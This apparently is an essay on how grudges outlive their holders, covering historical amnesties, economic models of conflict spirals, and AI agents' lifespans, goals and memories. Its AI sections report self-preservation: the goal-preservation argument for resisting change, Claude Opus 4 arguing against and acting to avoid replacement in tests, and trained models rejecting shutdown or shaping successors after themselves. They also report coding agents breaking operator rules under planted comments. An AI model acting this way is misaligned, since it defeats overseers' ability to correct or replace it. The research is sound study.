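A grudge outlives its victims only if it passes to people who did not suffer the injury. Much of this happens unintentionally. Mannheim thought that children absorb most of their attitudes from the people around them and become old enough to question those attitudes only at about 17. In a small town with few newcomers, everyone around a child may have absorbed the same attitude in the same way.

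Institutions can do the same for people who have just moved in. Schools in Greek martyr towns take pupils to massacre memorials, usually on the anniversary or a national holiday. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf held a yearly celebration of its 1337 attack on the Jews until 1968. Such ceremonies can continue after the last survivors have died, as long as someone organizes them on a set date.

An unsettled claim also gives people a practical reason to remember. In 2000 the Greek martyr towns formed an association that commemorates the victims and campaigns for reparations. Relatives of people killed at Distomo pursued a claim against Germany for years, and the case was before the International Court of Justice in 2012, at the height of the debt crisis.

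Political leaders can keep a grudge alive or help to end it. The political scientist Yinan He argues in *Comparing Post-War (West) German–Polish and Sino-Japanese Reconciliation* that national myths about the war at first kept West Germany and Poland apart, as they did China and Japan. From the 1970s, West Germany and Poland revised their accounts of the war and dealt with its legacy, which prepared the way for a deep reconciliation after the Cold War. China and Japan put history aside to establish diplomatic relations quickly, and their elites kept promoting myths that later hindered reconciliation.

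The wartime generation was dying in all four countries over the same decades, so mortality cannot explain why Germany and Poland reconciled and China and Japan didn't. With only two pairs to compare, many other differences could explain it. For example, Poland joined Germany in NATO and the European Union, while China and Japan remained on different sides of a military rivalry.

### Agreements to forget

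Some settlements have tried to deal with grudges directly rather than wait for the people who held them to die. In 403 BC the Athenians ended a civil war against the Thirty, an oligarchy that had put about 1,500 people to death. Both sides swore not to hold past wrongs against anyone (*mnēsikakein* is the Greek verb for doing so), except the Thirty and a few other officials. Those men were also covered if they agreed to answer for their conduct in office.

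The oath mainly restricted lawsuits and revenge, and a later law let a defendant block a case that violated the amnesty. Speech could be dangerous too. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, a politician named Archinus had the Council execute one man without trial for stirring up old grievances. But Athenians still remembered the past about ten years later, when a man named Mantitheus sought a seat on the Council and had to answer an accusation that he had served in the Thirty's cavalry.

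In 1598, Henry IV of France ended decades of war between Catholics and Protestants with the Edict of Nantes. Its first article ordered that the memory of the troubles be extinguished, as if they had never happened, and barred prosecutors and private citizens from raising them in any court. The second forbade people to revive the memory, take revenge, or insult or provoke each other over the past. The edict made exceptions for some crimes, such as rape and murders committed for private vengeance. Its wording comes close to an order to forget, but officials could punish people only for what they said or did.

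Henry IV declared the Edict of Nantes perpetual in 1598. His grandson, Louis XIV, revoked it in 1685, when everyone who had fought in the French Wars of Religion was dead. Louis had no memory of those wars, but he wanted a kingdom with one religion.

The Peace of Westphalia promised "perpetual oblivion and amnesty" for whatever the parties had said, written or done to each other since the troubles began in 1618. It prohibited revenge and cancelled claims for wartime damage and expenses. It did not forbid people to talk about the war, and carrying out the peace required them to remember much of what had happened. The treaty restored the religious arrangements of 1624, so officials had to find out who had held each church on the first day of that year.

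The Protestants of Augsburg have celebrated the peace since 1650. They chose 8 August, the date the imperial authorities had banned their worship in 1629. This did not violate the amnesty, which required people to give up claims and revenge but not to forget.

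## What forgetting does to a cycle of conflict

The amnesties in Athens, France and Germany limited what people could do about the past but did not erase their memories of it. Economists have used mathematical models to study what happens when the parties to a conflict no longer know how it began. In the best known of these models, forgetting helps to cause conflicts as well as ending them.

### A spiral that ends without a victory

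*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that meet in every period. A new player acts each time, and the groups take turns. Each player first responds to the player before him and then acts toward the player after him, and each act is either peaceful or hostile. A group is either normal or bad. Normal players prefer peace if they expect peace in return, while bad players are always hostile. Players know their own group's type but believe the other group is bad with probability μ0.

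A player knows nothing about past behaviour except how the last act toward him looked. A hostile act always looks hostile, but a peaceful one looks hostile with probability π. One such error can start a conflict spiral, a run of hostile acts in which each responds to the last. Player 1 thinks player 0 has attacked him, so he is hostile to player 2, who is then hostile to player 3.

A player who sees hostility in period *t* has two explanations for it. The other group may be bad, or somebody may have misread a peaceful act at any time since the start. The chance that nobody has done so in *t* periods is (1 − π)^*t*. By Bayes' rule, the player's belief that the other group is bad is therefore

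μ*t* = μ0 / (μ0 + (1 − μ0)(1 − (1 − π)^*t*)).

As periods pass, it becomes more likely that the conflict started by accident, so hostility becomes weaker evidence about the other group, and the belief falls back toward μ0.

A peaceful act pays off only if the other group is normal and reads the act correctly. Let *P* be a player's payoff when both acts are peaceful, *H* his payoff when both are hostile, and *S* his payoff when he is peaceful and the other player is hostile. He will try peace if his belief that the other group is bad is below

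μ* = 1 − (*H* − *S*) / [(1 − π)(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose μ0 is 0.1, π is 0.05, and the three payoffs are 1, 0.6 and 0. The cutoff μ* is then 0.368. A hostile act brings a guaranteed payoff of 0.6, so a player who has just seen hostility compares that with the expected payoff from a peaceful act.

| Player | Belief that the other group is bad | Expected payoff from a peaceful act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
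| 1 | 0.690 | 0.29 | Hostile |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.44 | Hostile |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.53 | Hostile |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.594 | Hostile |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.64 | Peaceful |

Player 5 tries peace although the last action he saw was hostile. If the other group is normal and reads his act correctly, the spiral ends. Player 6 is then in player 1's position, and the cycle starts again. If the other group is bad, the attempt fails, and the normal group tries again ten periods later, when its turn next coincides with a restart.

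Two normal groups with these numbers spend about 14% of their time in conflict. If players misread one peaceful act in 1,000 instead of one in 20, that share falls only to about 9%. Spirals start far less often, but they last about 95 periods on average instead of about three, because hostility is now such strong evidence of a bad group that players try peace only every 183 periods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share of time in conflict does not approach zero as misreadings become rarer, unless the initial suspicion μ0 also approaches zero.

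Player 5 has to know that five periods have passed, which is an odd requirement for someone who remembers little else. In a version where players don't know the date, they choose at random whether to answer hostility with peace. With the same numbers, they choose peace 22% of the time, and conflict takes up 19% of all periods. The cycles also survive if players remember the last ten or hundred signals, or a fixed number of old grievances, although attempts at peace no longer come at regular intervals. The mechanism therefore works even when players remember a lot, as long as their memory has some limit.

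### How forgetting keeps the spiral going

Player 2 belongs to the same group as player 0, who acted peacefully. If player 2 knew that player 1 had misread that act, he would see player 1's hostility as a response to a mistake. He would learn nothing from it about the other group, so his belief would stay at 0.1 and he would act peacefully. The conflict would probably end three periods before player 5 had a chance to end it.

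Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that spirals depend on ignorance of how the trouble began, because a side that understood this would try to correct it. In their model, then, forgetting repairs the damage, but the damage could not have lasted without forgetting. This weakens the argument that conflicts between agents with perfect memories would be harder to end, since some of those conflicts would never develop.

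One of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical examples is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. Another conflict, La Violencia, broke out in 1948, and the parties agreed to share power in 1957. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote in support, wrote that the leaders had learned from earlier compromises, failed negotiations and the horror of the war. That suggests the leaders remembered a great deal and had not lost track of who started the fighting. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that establishing whether their mechanism ends real conflicts would take serious empirical work.

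### One shared record or two private ones

Two sides with perfect memories may still disagree about what happened. Player 2 needed to know how player 1 had interpreted an earlier act, which he would not learn by remembering everything his own group had seen and done.

In a later work, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate these cases. Two lasting players, A and B, now take turns moving first, and each remembers every signal it has received. The numbers from the example still give a cutoff of 0.368. (The new version also needs a payoff for being hostile to a peaceful opponent, say 0.8.)

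With a shared record, both sides can see how each act looked to the side that received it. Suppose B misreads A's peaceful opening and turns hostile. A can see B's mistake, so it doesn't take the hostility as evidence that B is bad. A keeps acting peacefully until B reads one of its acts correctly. B has a 95% chance of doing so at the next attempt. One correct reading is enough, because in this model a hostile act never looks peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players with a shared record eventually reach lasting peace.

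With private records, A knows that it acted peacefully but not how the act looked to B. When B turns hostile, A can think of two innocent explanations: B misread A's act, or A has just misread B's. Even allowing for both, A's belief that B is bad rises to 0.53, so A becomes hostile too. B's belief that A is bad was already 0.69, and A's hostility doesn't change it, because B expects hostility whether A is normal or bad. From then on, neither side's actions give the other any new information, and the conflict never ends, even though both remember everything they saw. Two AI agents that each kept a flawless log of their own observations could end up in the same position if neither could check the other's log.

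Perfect private memory also has an advantage, because players never forget good news. If B reads A's opening act correctly, it knows permanently that A is normal, and it keeps trying peace until A learns the same about B. In the example, two normal players have a 5% chance of permanent conflict and a 95% chance of eventual peace. Averaged over many pairs, this is less conflict than the 14% that players with one-signal memories suffer, but all of the lasting conflict falls on the unlucky pairs. Accurate perception is also much more valuable to players with long memories. If only one peaceful act in 1,000 looks hostile, their chance of permanent conflict falls to 0.1%, while forgetful players still spend 9% of the time fighting.

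The permanent conflict also depends on each side caring only about the current period. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume this so that nobody acts peacefully just to learn about the other side. If A did look ahead, a peaceful act when it first considers turning hostile would lower its expected payoff by about 0.16 in that period, but would have a 44% chance of raising its payoff by 0.4 in every later period. This would be worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.47. The calculation is rough, because it ignores later misreadings and B's own attempts at peace, but it suggests that fairly patient players might escape permanent conflict.

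### When everyone remembers the wars but not the reasons

A shared record can fail if it leaves out why people acted as they did. *War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) models two ethnic groups, A and B, whose members trade with each other in peacetime. In each generation, group A decides whether to attack. Group B doesn't know whether A is trustworthy, so it judges from its knowledge of every past war.

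If group A is trustworthy, it normally keeps the peace with group B because war would destroy valuable trade. Occasionally, though, war is so tempting that any group would attack, or so costly that none would, and B cannot tell when. A war therefore lowers B's trust without proving that A is untrustworthy. If trust falls far enough, there is so little trade that even a trustworthy A has little to lose, and it attacks in ordinary times too. B then learns nothing about A from further wars. It learns nothing from peace either, since A may only have been waiting for a better opportunity, so trust never recovers.

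An invented example shows how much depends on early luck. Suppose that A is trustworthy and that the two kinds of unusual generation, tempting and costly, each occur 20% of the time. B starts with odds of 9 to 1 that A is trustworthy, and trust collapses if the odds fall below 1 to 1. Each war divides the odds by four and each peaceful generation multiplies them by four, so trust collapses once wars outnumber peaceful generations by two. Under Rohner and colleagues' formula, the chance of this ever happening is (0.2/0.8)², or about 6%. If the first generation fights, the chance rises to 25%. After a collapse, war breaks out in 80% of generations instead of 20%. Without a collapse, B gradually becomes sure that A is trustworthy, and war stays rare.

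Information accumulates in *War Signals*, whereas players keep losing it in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict*. Groups with a fixed character therefore end up either in a permanent trap or with lasting trust, and do not cycle between the two. But accumulation alone doesn't explain why a shared record can fail in *War Signals* when it succeeds in *Cycles of Conflict*. In *Cycles of Conflict*, a bad group can never appear peaceful, so one peaceful signal proves that a group is good. In *War Signals*, an untrustworthy group sometimes keeps the peace because war would do it too much harm. Rohner and colleagues note that the trap would disappear without those occasions, because peace would then prove that group A was trustworthy.

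The trap can also disappear if groups change. Rohner and colleagues give the example of the Vikings, whose Scandinavian descendants have a reputation for peacefulness. If B knows that A's character may have changed since the last war, B gradually gives old wars less weight, even if it remembers them all. Trust drifts back toward a long-run average, and if that average is high enough, periods of war and peace alternate. Agents that knew each other's goals were fixed would not have this reason to discount old wars.

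In another version of the model, forgetting helps keep the trap in place. Some members of B discover A's true character by trading with it and tell their children, but some families lose the knowledge. Suppose one uninformed trader in ten learns the truth in each peaceful generation. If one family in five forgets, the informed share of B can never exceed about 29%. If only one in 50 forgets, it can reach 83%. With enough informed traders, a trustworthy A always has too much trade to lose, and the trap cannot exist. These traders' private memories promote peace because they are accurate and concern A's character, not just its past actions.

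Rohner and colleagues also report that, between 1949 and 2008, a country with a civil war in one five-year period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next. The difference was still 30 points after they controlled for income, democracy, ethnic divisions and other conditions. This fits their theory, but sixty years of data is too little to tell a permanent trap from a long cycle that will eventually end.

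### False memories and useful ones

What a new leader knows about an old conflict often comes from his predecessor. *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009) models two countries whose leaders each serve for one period. A leader sees what both countries do during his term and leaves a private message for his successor. The successor can also consult public evidence about the past, which is informative but imperfect.

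In a numerical example from Anderlini and colleagues, each country loses 10 per period in all-out war and gains 2 per period from mutual cooperation. A country can always limit its loss to 8 by defending itself instead. Two immortal countries with perfect memories would therefore never get stuck in near-constant war, since either could do better by defending itself. But Anderlini and colleagues prove that short-lived leaders who care enough about their countries' future can end up fighting in, for instance, 99 of every 100 periods.

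If a French leader refuses to wage war, he saves France 2 in that period, but German leaders then exploit France whenever peace returns, so France loses 1 in those periods instead of gaining 2. Later French leaders could protect themselves if they believed their predecessors' messages that Germany is punishing France, but they assume the messages are mistaken and cooperate as usual. The first leader expects them to make this error, so he wages a war he knows to be disastrous.

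Imperfect public evidence doesn't correct the false belief, however good it is. Leaders trust a predecessor's private messages more because the predecessor saw events directly and could have known more than the evidence shows. Either perfect public evidence or the absence of private messages would rule out near-constant war. Giving leaders a worse view of their rival is another remedy. If a leader can observe the other country's current actions only through the same imperfect evidence as everyone else, he has no inside knowledge to pass on, and the false belief no longer persists.

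The proof shows only that near-constant war is possible. Truthful messages are also possible in the same game, and the result depends on particular assumptions about which mistakes leaders consider most likely. Anderlini and colleagues do cite laboratory experiments in which advice from one group of players to the next preserved both good and bad conventions better than access to the historical record did.

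Governments sometimes restrict what the next generation learns. After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda's new government suspended history teaching in schools until at least 2006. Monte and Toledo (2024), in *Shaping the Truth*, ask what leaders should tell the young if they want as much peace as possible. In their model, the cost of war changes over time, and people discover the current cost only by fighting. The longer a peace lasts, the less anyone knows about what a new war would cost, and losing that knowledge can end the peace even when nobody holds a grudge.

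A leader who has seen the latest war can tell the young that another would be ruinous, whether or not this is true. Suppose it is true 30% of the time, and the young keep the peace if they are at least 60% sure of it. A leader who gives the warning only when it is true persuades them 30% of the time and leaves them certain. A leader who also gives it in some of the other cases can persuade them half the time, but leaves them only 60% sure. If there is a 10% chance in each generation that war changes from ruinous to bearable or back, peace lasts eight generations when the young start out certain, but only one when they start out 60% sure. Monte and Toledo accordingly find that leaders should stay close to the truth when conditions change slowly and distort it more when they change fast.

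### Peace offers that leak

Rivals can also try to prevent a spiral by talking to each other. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov 2025) adds messages to a model much like that of *Cycles of Conflict*. A player who believes he has seen hostility can, at some loss to himself, send the other side a private reassurance. Bad players sometimes do the same, so these messages are never fully convincing, but they prevent some conflicts from starting.

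Private messages don't shorten conflicts once they start. In this model, a conflict between normal groups ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 5% of the time, the average conflict lasts 20 periods with or without messages. This is partly because Gyarmathy and Lukyanov model players who respond the same way however long the groups have been meeting, so none of them reasons, as player 5 did, that the conflict probably began by accident.

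Messages can prolong conflicts if they sometimes leak, because a leak shows everyone that one side offered peace and whether the offer worked. Later players may trust each other from then on if they see an offer succeed, but if they see one fail, they may reject every new offer, and the conflict can become permanent. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, depending on how later players respond to the record. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend private channels unless the public is likely to rally around a success.

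Their public record contains much less than the shared record that leads to peace in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's later model. It includes only the latest leaked offer and its result, not how each side interpreted the other's acts. Someone who knows only that an offer failed cannot tell whether a bad group rejected it or two normal groups misunderstood each other.

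## Whether AI agents live long, keep their goals and forget nothing

In a mathematical model of conflict, the researcher decides how much each side remembers and how soon a new player takes over. People who build AI agents make similar decisions. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which produces text and commands, and software that lets it use tools and keep records. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets through training. An agent's lifespan, goals and memory therefore depend on what people do with its weights, instructions and records, which they can change separately.

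### Agents that need not age

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be long-lived. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such systems would not age, and if their owners kept copies in many places, no single accident or assassination could destroy them. That would remove the succession problem, which Bryan Caplan considered by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Sandberg's estimate suggests that ageing matters less for the average dictator than Caplan's view implies.

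Copying also protects the stored information. Suppose each digit in a file has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year. If the owner keeps three copies and resets every digit to the majority value, the chance of an error per digit falls to about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. The method fails if one event damages all the copies, so the report recommends keeping them far apart.

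In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes death as a "natural brake" on entrenched values. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. In that case neither the ruler nor his support coalition would ever change, and research on how wars end has linked peace to changes in both.

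Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that such stability will become feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build it. Developers could keep current AI models running for decades, but they replace them for commercial reasons.

### Models that last about a year

Recent AI models have had even shorter careers than the median ruler's two years. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists their retirement dates in *Model deprecations*. These are the models from 2025 that it had retired by early December 2026:

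| Model | Date of version | Retired | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

OpenAI has removed some models from its chatbot even sooner. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

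Models don't wear out. Their service lives are short because developers choose to retire them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and that it retires old models to make room for new ones. If progress slowed or old models became cheap to run, developers might retire them less often.

Retirement is also reversible as long as somebody keeps the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their development and record any preferences they express about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went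 beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for other models.

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a long campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, but restored it within days because users complained. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. In July 2026, a coalition asked the company to publish the model's weights or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

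Retiring a model therefore differs from a leader's death, because the developer can bring the model back with the same dispositions it had before.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The argument that advanced agents would keep their goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent judges each option by how well it serves its current goals. If the agent let somebody change those goals, its future self would work toward something else and would probably achieve less of what the agent wants now. So the agent has a reason to resist the change, even if it places no value on its own survival.

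Suppose an AI agent wants as much of the catch from a fishing ground as it can get. It expects 70% if it keeps this goal, but only 50% if its developer makes it content with an equal share. The changed agent would be satisfied with 50%, but the current agent judges the change by its present goal and so sees a loss of 20% of the catch. A human ruler may feel the same about a conciliatory successor, but he cannot put off the succession forever.

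The argument applies only to agents that care about future outcomes, can foresee the change and can do something about it. An agent whose goal is to do whatever its operator currently wants loses nothing when the operator changes his mind. Omohundro also described cases in which an agent would want to change its own goals. For example, an agent that has never been injured might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm it, and show this grudge to an opponent to deter an attack.

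Some models have behaved roughly as the argument predicts. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. An agent worried only about being switched off would not care so much about its replacement's values. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means of avoiding replacement, but when the scenario left it none, it took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions.

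Newer models seem significantly less averse to their own retirement than older Claude models, according to Fiora Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs. She suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. Whatever the cause, resistance to replacement isn't a fixed feature of capable models.

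### How well current agents keep their goals

Goals can also change without anyone intending it, which researchers call goal drift. In an early test, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent was told to pursue one goal, such as maximizing profit, but received news articles and emails containing pressure to pursue another, such as cutting carbon emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). With a simple instruction to maximize profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift significantly, and the best agent then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

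Later models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with forceful instructions and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds in any of the newer models, though an older one, GPT-4o-mini, still drifted.

Agents can still drift from their instructions when these conflict with values learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow through twelve tasks and placed comments in the code urging them to break it. When the rule favoured speed and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. It drifted far less when speed and security were swapped.

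This kind of drift moves the agent closer to the values it learned in training. An agent ordered to pursue a rivalry might therefore soften over time if its training made it cooperative, or abandon a truce if its training made it competitive. Nobody has tested this for rivalries. Saebo and colleagues used only values related to safety, such as security and privacy.

An agent can also fail to act on a goal without having adopted a different one. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two such failures. In one, the goal disappears from the text the model is working with. In the other, the goal is still there, but the model loses track of what it refers to. An agent that had promised to stay out of a rival's northern waters might forget the promise or apply it to the wrong waters, and the rival could not easily tell either mistake from a deliberate violation.

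Developers can change a model's dispositions much faster than drift does. 量子位 recounts that in late April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised even clearly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later. The model's behavior had changed considerably within a week, while its name stayed the same.

Stable goals may still be possible. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could keep an original copy of an AI system and consult it whenever later copies faced a difficult decision. It could also let many copies vote, so that random changes cancelled out, or return each copy to a tested state after every task. The co-authors think it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate drift from within, though they say they cannot rule out every source of it. The methods also depend on people already knowing how to give an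 AI system the intended goals.

Returning an agent to a tested state erases whatever it learned on the job. If it starts afresh each day, it must get its history of past dealings from somewhere else. Letting it keep a long record instead gives it more opportunity to drift. The operator can at least give an agent the fresh start that Mannheim thought immortal people would need.

### What agents lose and distort

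A language model can process only the text in its context window, which has a limited length. Ordinary use doesn't change its weights, so by default nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Developers can add memory with software that keeps a complete log, or that saves selected facts in a separate store and retrieves them when they seem relevant. When the window fills up, the software may replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction.

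An agent can have a complete log of its past, but it acts only on the part that reaches its context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the loss of information in compaction, which summarizes earlier context to save space, as an unsolved problem and a possible cause of goal drift. A summary might keep the fact that a rival broke an agreement and leave out the compensation he later paid. Human memory is selective too, but a person's resentment usually fades gradually, whereas compaction can remove a fact in one step.

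Agents also make mistakes about information in their context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes one such failure, "state drift", in which an agent has the current facts in its context but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of them. Suppose two agents agree on a fishing boundary in January and move it in June. If one has both agreements in its context but follows the first, it will fish in the other's waters. Such a mistake could start the kind of conflict spiral Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, even though neither agent has forgotten anything.

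A larger context window would not prevent every breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for up to 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in an unproductive loop and rarely recovers. These failures are not clearly linked to how full the context window is.

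A longer record of past play, even an accurate one, can make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see eighty.

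In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shared record keeps the peace, but the complete list of recent moves that these players shared often failed to do so. A list of moves shows that someone defected but not why, and the record of past wars in Rohner and colleagues' model has the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so much of the earlier drop was due to the content of the record. In the other ten combinations, the players cooperated at least 95% of the time whatever they could see, and their written reasoning referred more often to future gains. Training one model on that kind of reasoning raised its cooperation in all four games. All seven models were open and weaker than the best models of 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in stronger models.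 But the experiment does not support the idea that perfect memory always makes agents hold grudges.

### Whether current models forgive

In repeated games, a player forgives if it cooperates again after the other has defected. Akata and colleagues (2025) tested much older models and found GPT-4 especially unforgiving. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it defected permanently after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated again. Other old models, including GPT-3.5, were more lenient. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 standard strategies and found that they retaliated when provoked but were also generous.

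Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four models from 2025 and 2026. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. These are the rates of cooperation when one copy had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised:

| Model | Copy that had defected | Its victim |
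|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

A player that never forgave would have a zero in the last column. None of the four does, so none behaves as GPT-4 did. But the victims made only one further move, so a victim that punished the defector once and then forgave would look the same as one that stayed hostile forever.

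GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always returned to cooperation after both copies had defected. They seem to do so less readily when only one copy had defected. In a second experiment, an agent could back up its apology by taking over some of its victim's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after a one-sided defection, both copies then cooperated, but the same was not true of Claude and Mistral.

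Being able to talk also seems to help agents return to cooperation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes games in which players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. After mutual defection, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time when they could not send messages and 22% when they could. Messages about their next moves may have helped them tell accidents from exploitation.

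Models differ so much in how forgiving they are that replacing an agent's model could change its attitude to a rival, much as a new ruler might change a country's. The new model could be less forgiving than the old one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that models from different developers and generations differ in how they cooperate.

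### Whether a successor inherits the quarrel

Most agents today act for a company or a person, and that principal has the stake in any dispute. Replacing the agent's model is therefore more like replacing an ambassador than replacing a king. Under Vattel's reasoning about treaties made by republics, a company would remain bound by a deal after it retired the model that negotiated it. The company would also keep its own reasons to continue the quarrel.

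The question is harder for an agent that pursues goals of its own, because it's unclear what counts as the same party. A thousand copies of one model may run at once with different instructions and histories. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews several proposals for what counts as one AI individual. Some identify the individual with a single running conversation, and others with a character the model can play in many conversations. The paper argues that two systems can share the same "functional self" and still be separate subjects whose welfare might matter. If so, an injury to one copy would not automatically be an injury to the others, however similar they are.

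What a model treats as itself also depends on training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained different versions of five open models to identify with their weights, the current running process, the whole family of related models, their goal or their preferences. The training text described only what "I" meant and when it would end, and expressed no wishes. Each version still became more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it identified with.

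The versions also differed in how they treated copies. Before training, the models almost never said that an identical copy was themselves, and they approved 47% of proposals to shut them down and give their work to such a copy. Versions that identified with their goal approved 95%, while those that identified with the running process approved only 11%. So whether a model treats this replacement as an ending or a continuation can depend on what its developer has taught it about itself.

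A successor can also inherit a quarrel through its predecessor's records. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal for 30 rounds of running the simulated fund, then had newer models take over with everything it had done in view. Several models that had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start continued the drift, and two of them generally made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

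In another test, the researchers reversed a model's instructions halfway through but left its earlier actions in the record. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A version that reasoned at length before acting usually switched to the new one.

These experiments were about investments, but they suggest that a new model could continue an old dispute simply because the record is full of hostile moves. An operator who wanted a fresh start would then need to replace both the model and the record. The operator can delete the record, an option Henry IV did not have when he forbade his subjects to revive the memory of the religious wars.

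A model might even pass on its attitudes deliberately if developers let it help train its successor. Hao and Ho asked their models to choose how to set up a more capable successor. The untrained models chose to make it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and about as often chose to make it a continuation of themselves. The choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho didn't ask whether the models would pass on hostility toward a rival. But a model that wanted its preferences to continue would have a reason to pass on its hostility too.

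## Bargaining between parties that are never replaced

Current AI agents only partly have long lives, stable goals and complete memories, and their developers can take any of these away. Suppose future agents have all three. Two of them, each with its own goals, share a fishing ground that each would rather hold alone. Nobody will ever replace either agent, and both know it.

Agents that are never replaced lose one benefit of turnover, the hope of a gentler opponent. In the earlier waiting example, the state whose rival never changed leaders did better to fight at once, and both agents are in that state's position. They also have more reason than most rulers to care about the distant future, which affects both how they bargain and whether they fight.

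### Why patient parties hold out

A ruler who cares only about his own time in office discounts future rewards both because they matter less to him than immediate ones and because he may not be there to receive them. If he values next year's rewards at 99% of this year's and has an 8% chance of losing power each year, his discount factor is 0.99 × 0.92, or about 0.91. An agent with the same preferences and no risk of replacement has a discount factor of 0.99.

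In the standard theory of cooperation, patience helps parties keep a deal, because a patient party loses more when cheating destroys it. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that patience also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms before agreeing to one.

In his model, the parties first choose between two deals, each favouring one side, and both suffer losses until one gives in. They then carry out the deal. Either can cheat and profit until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

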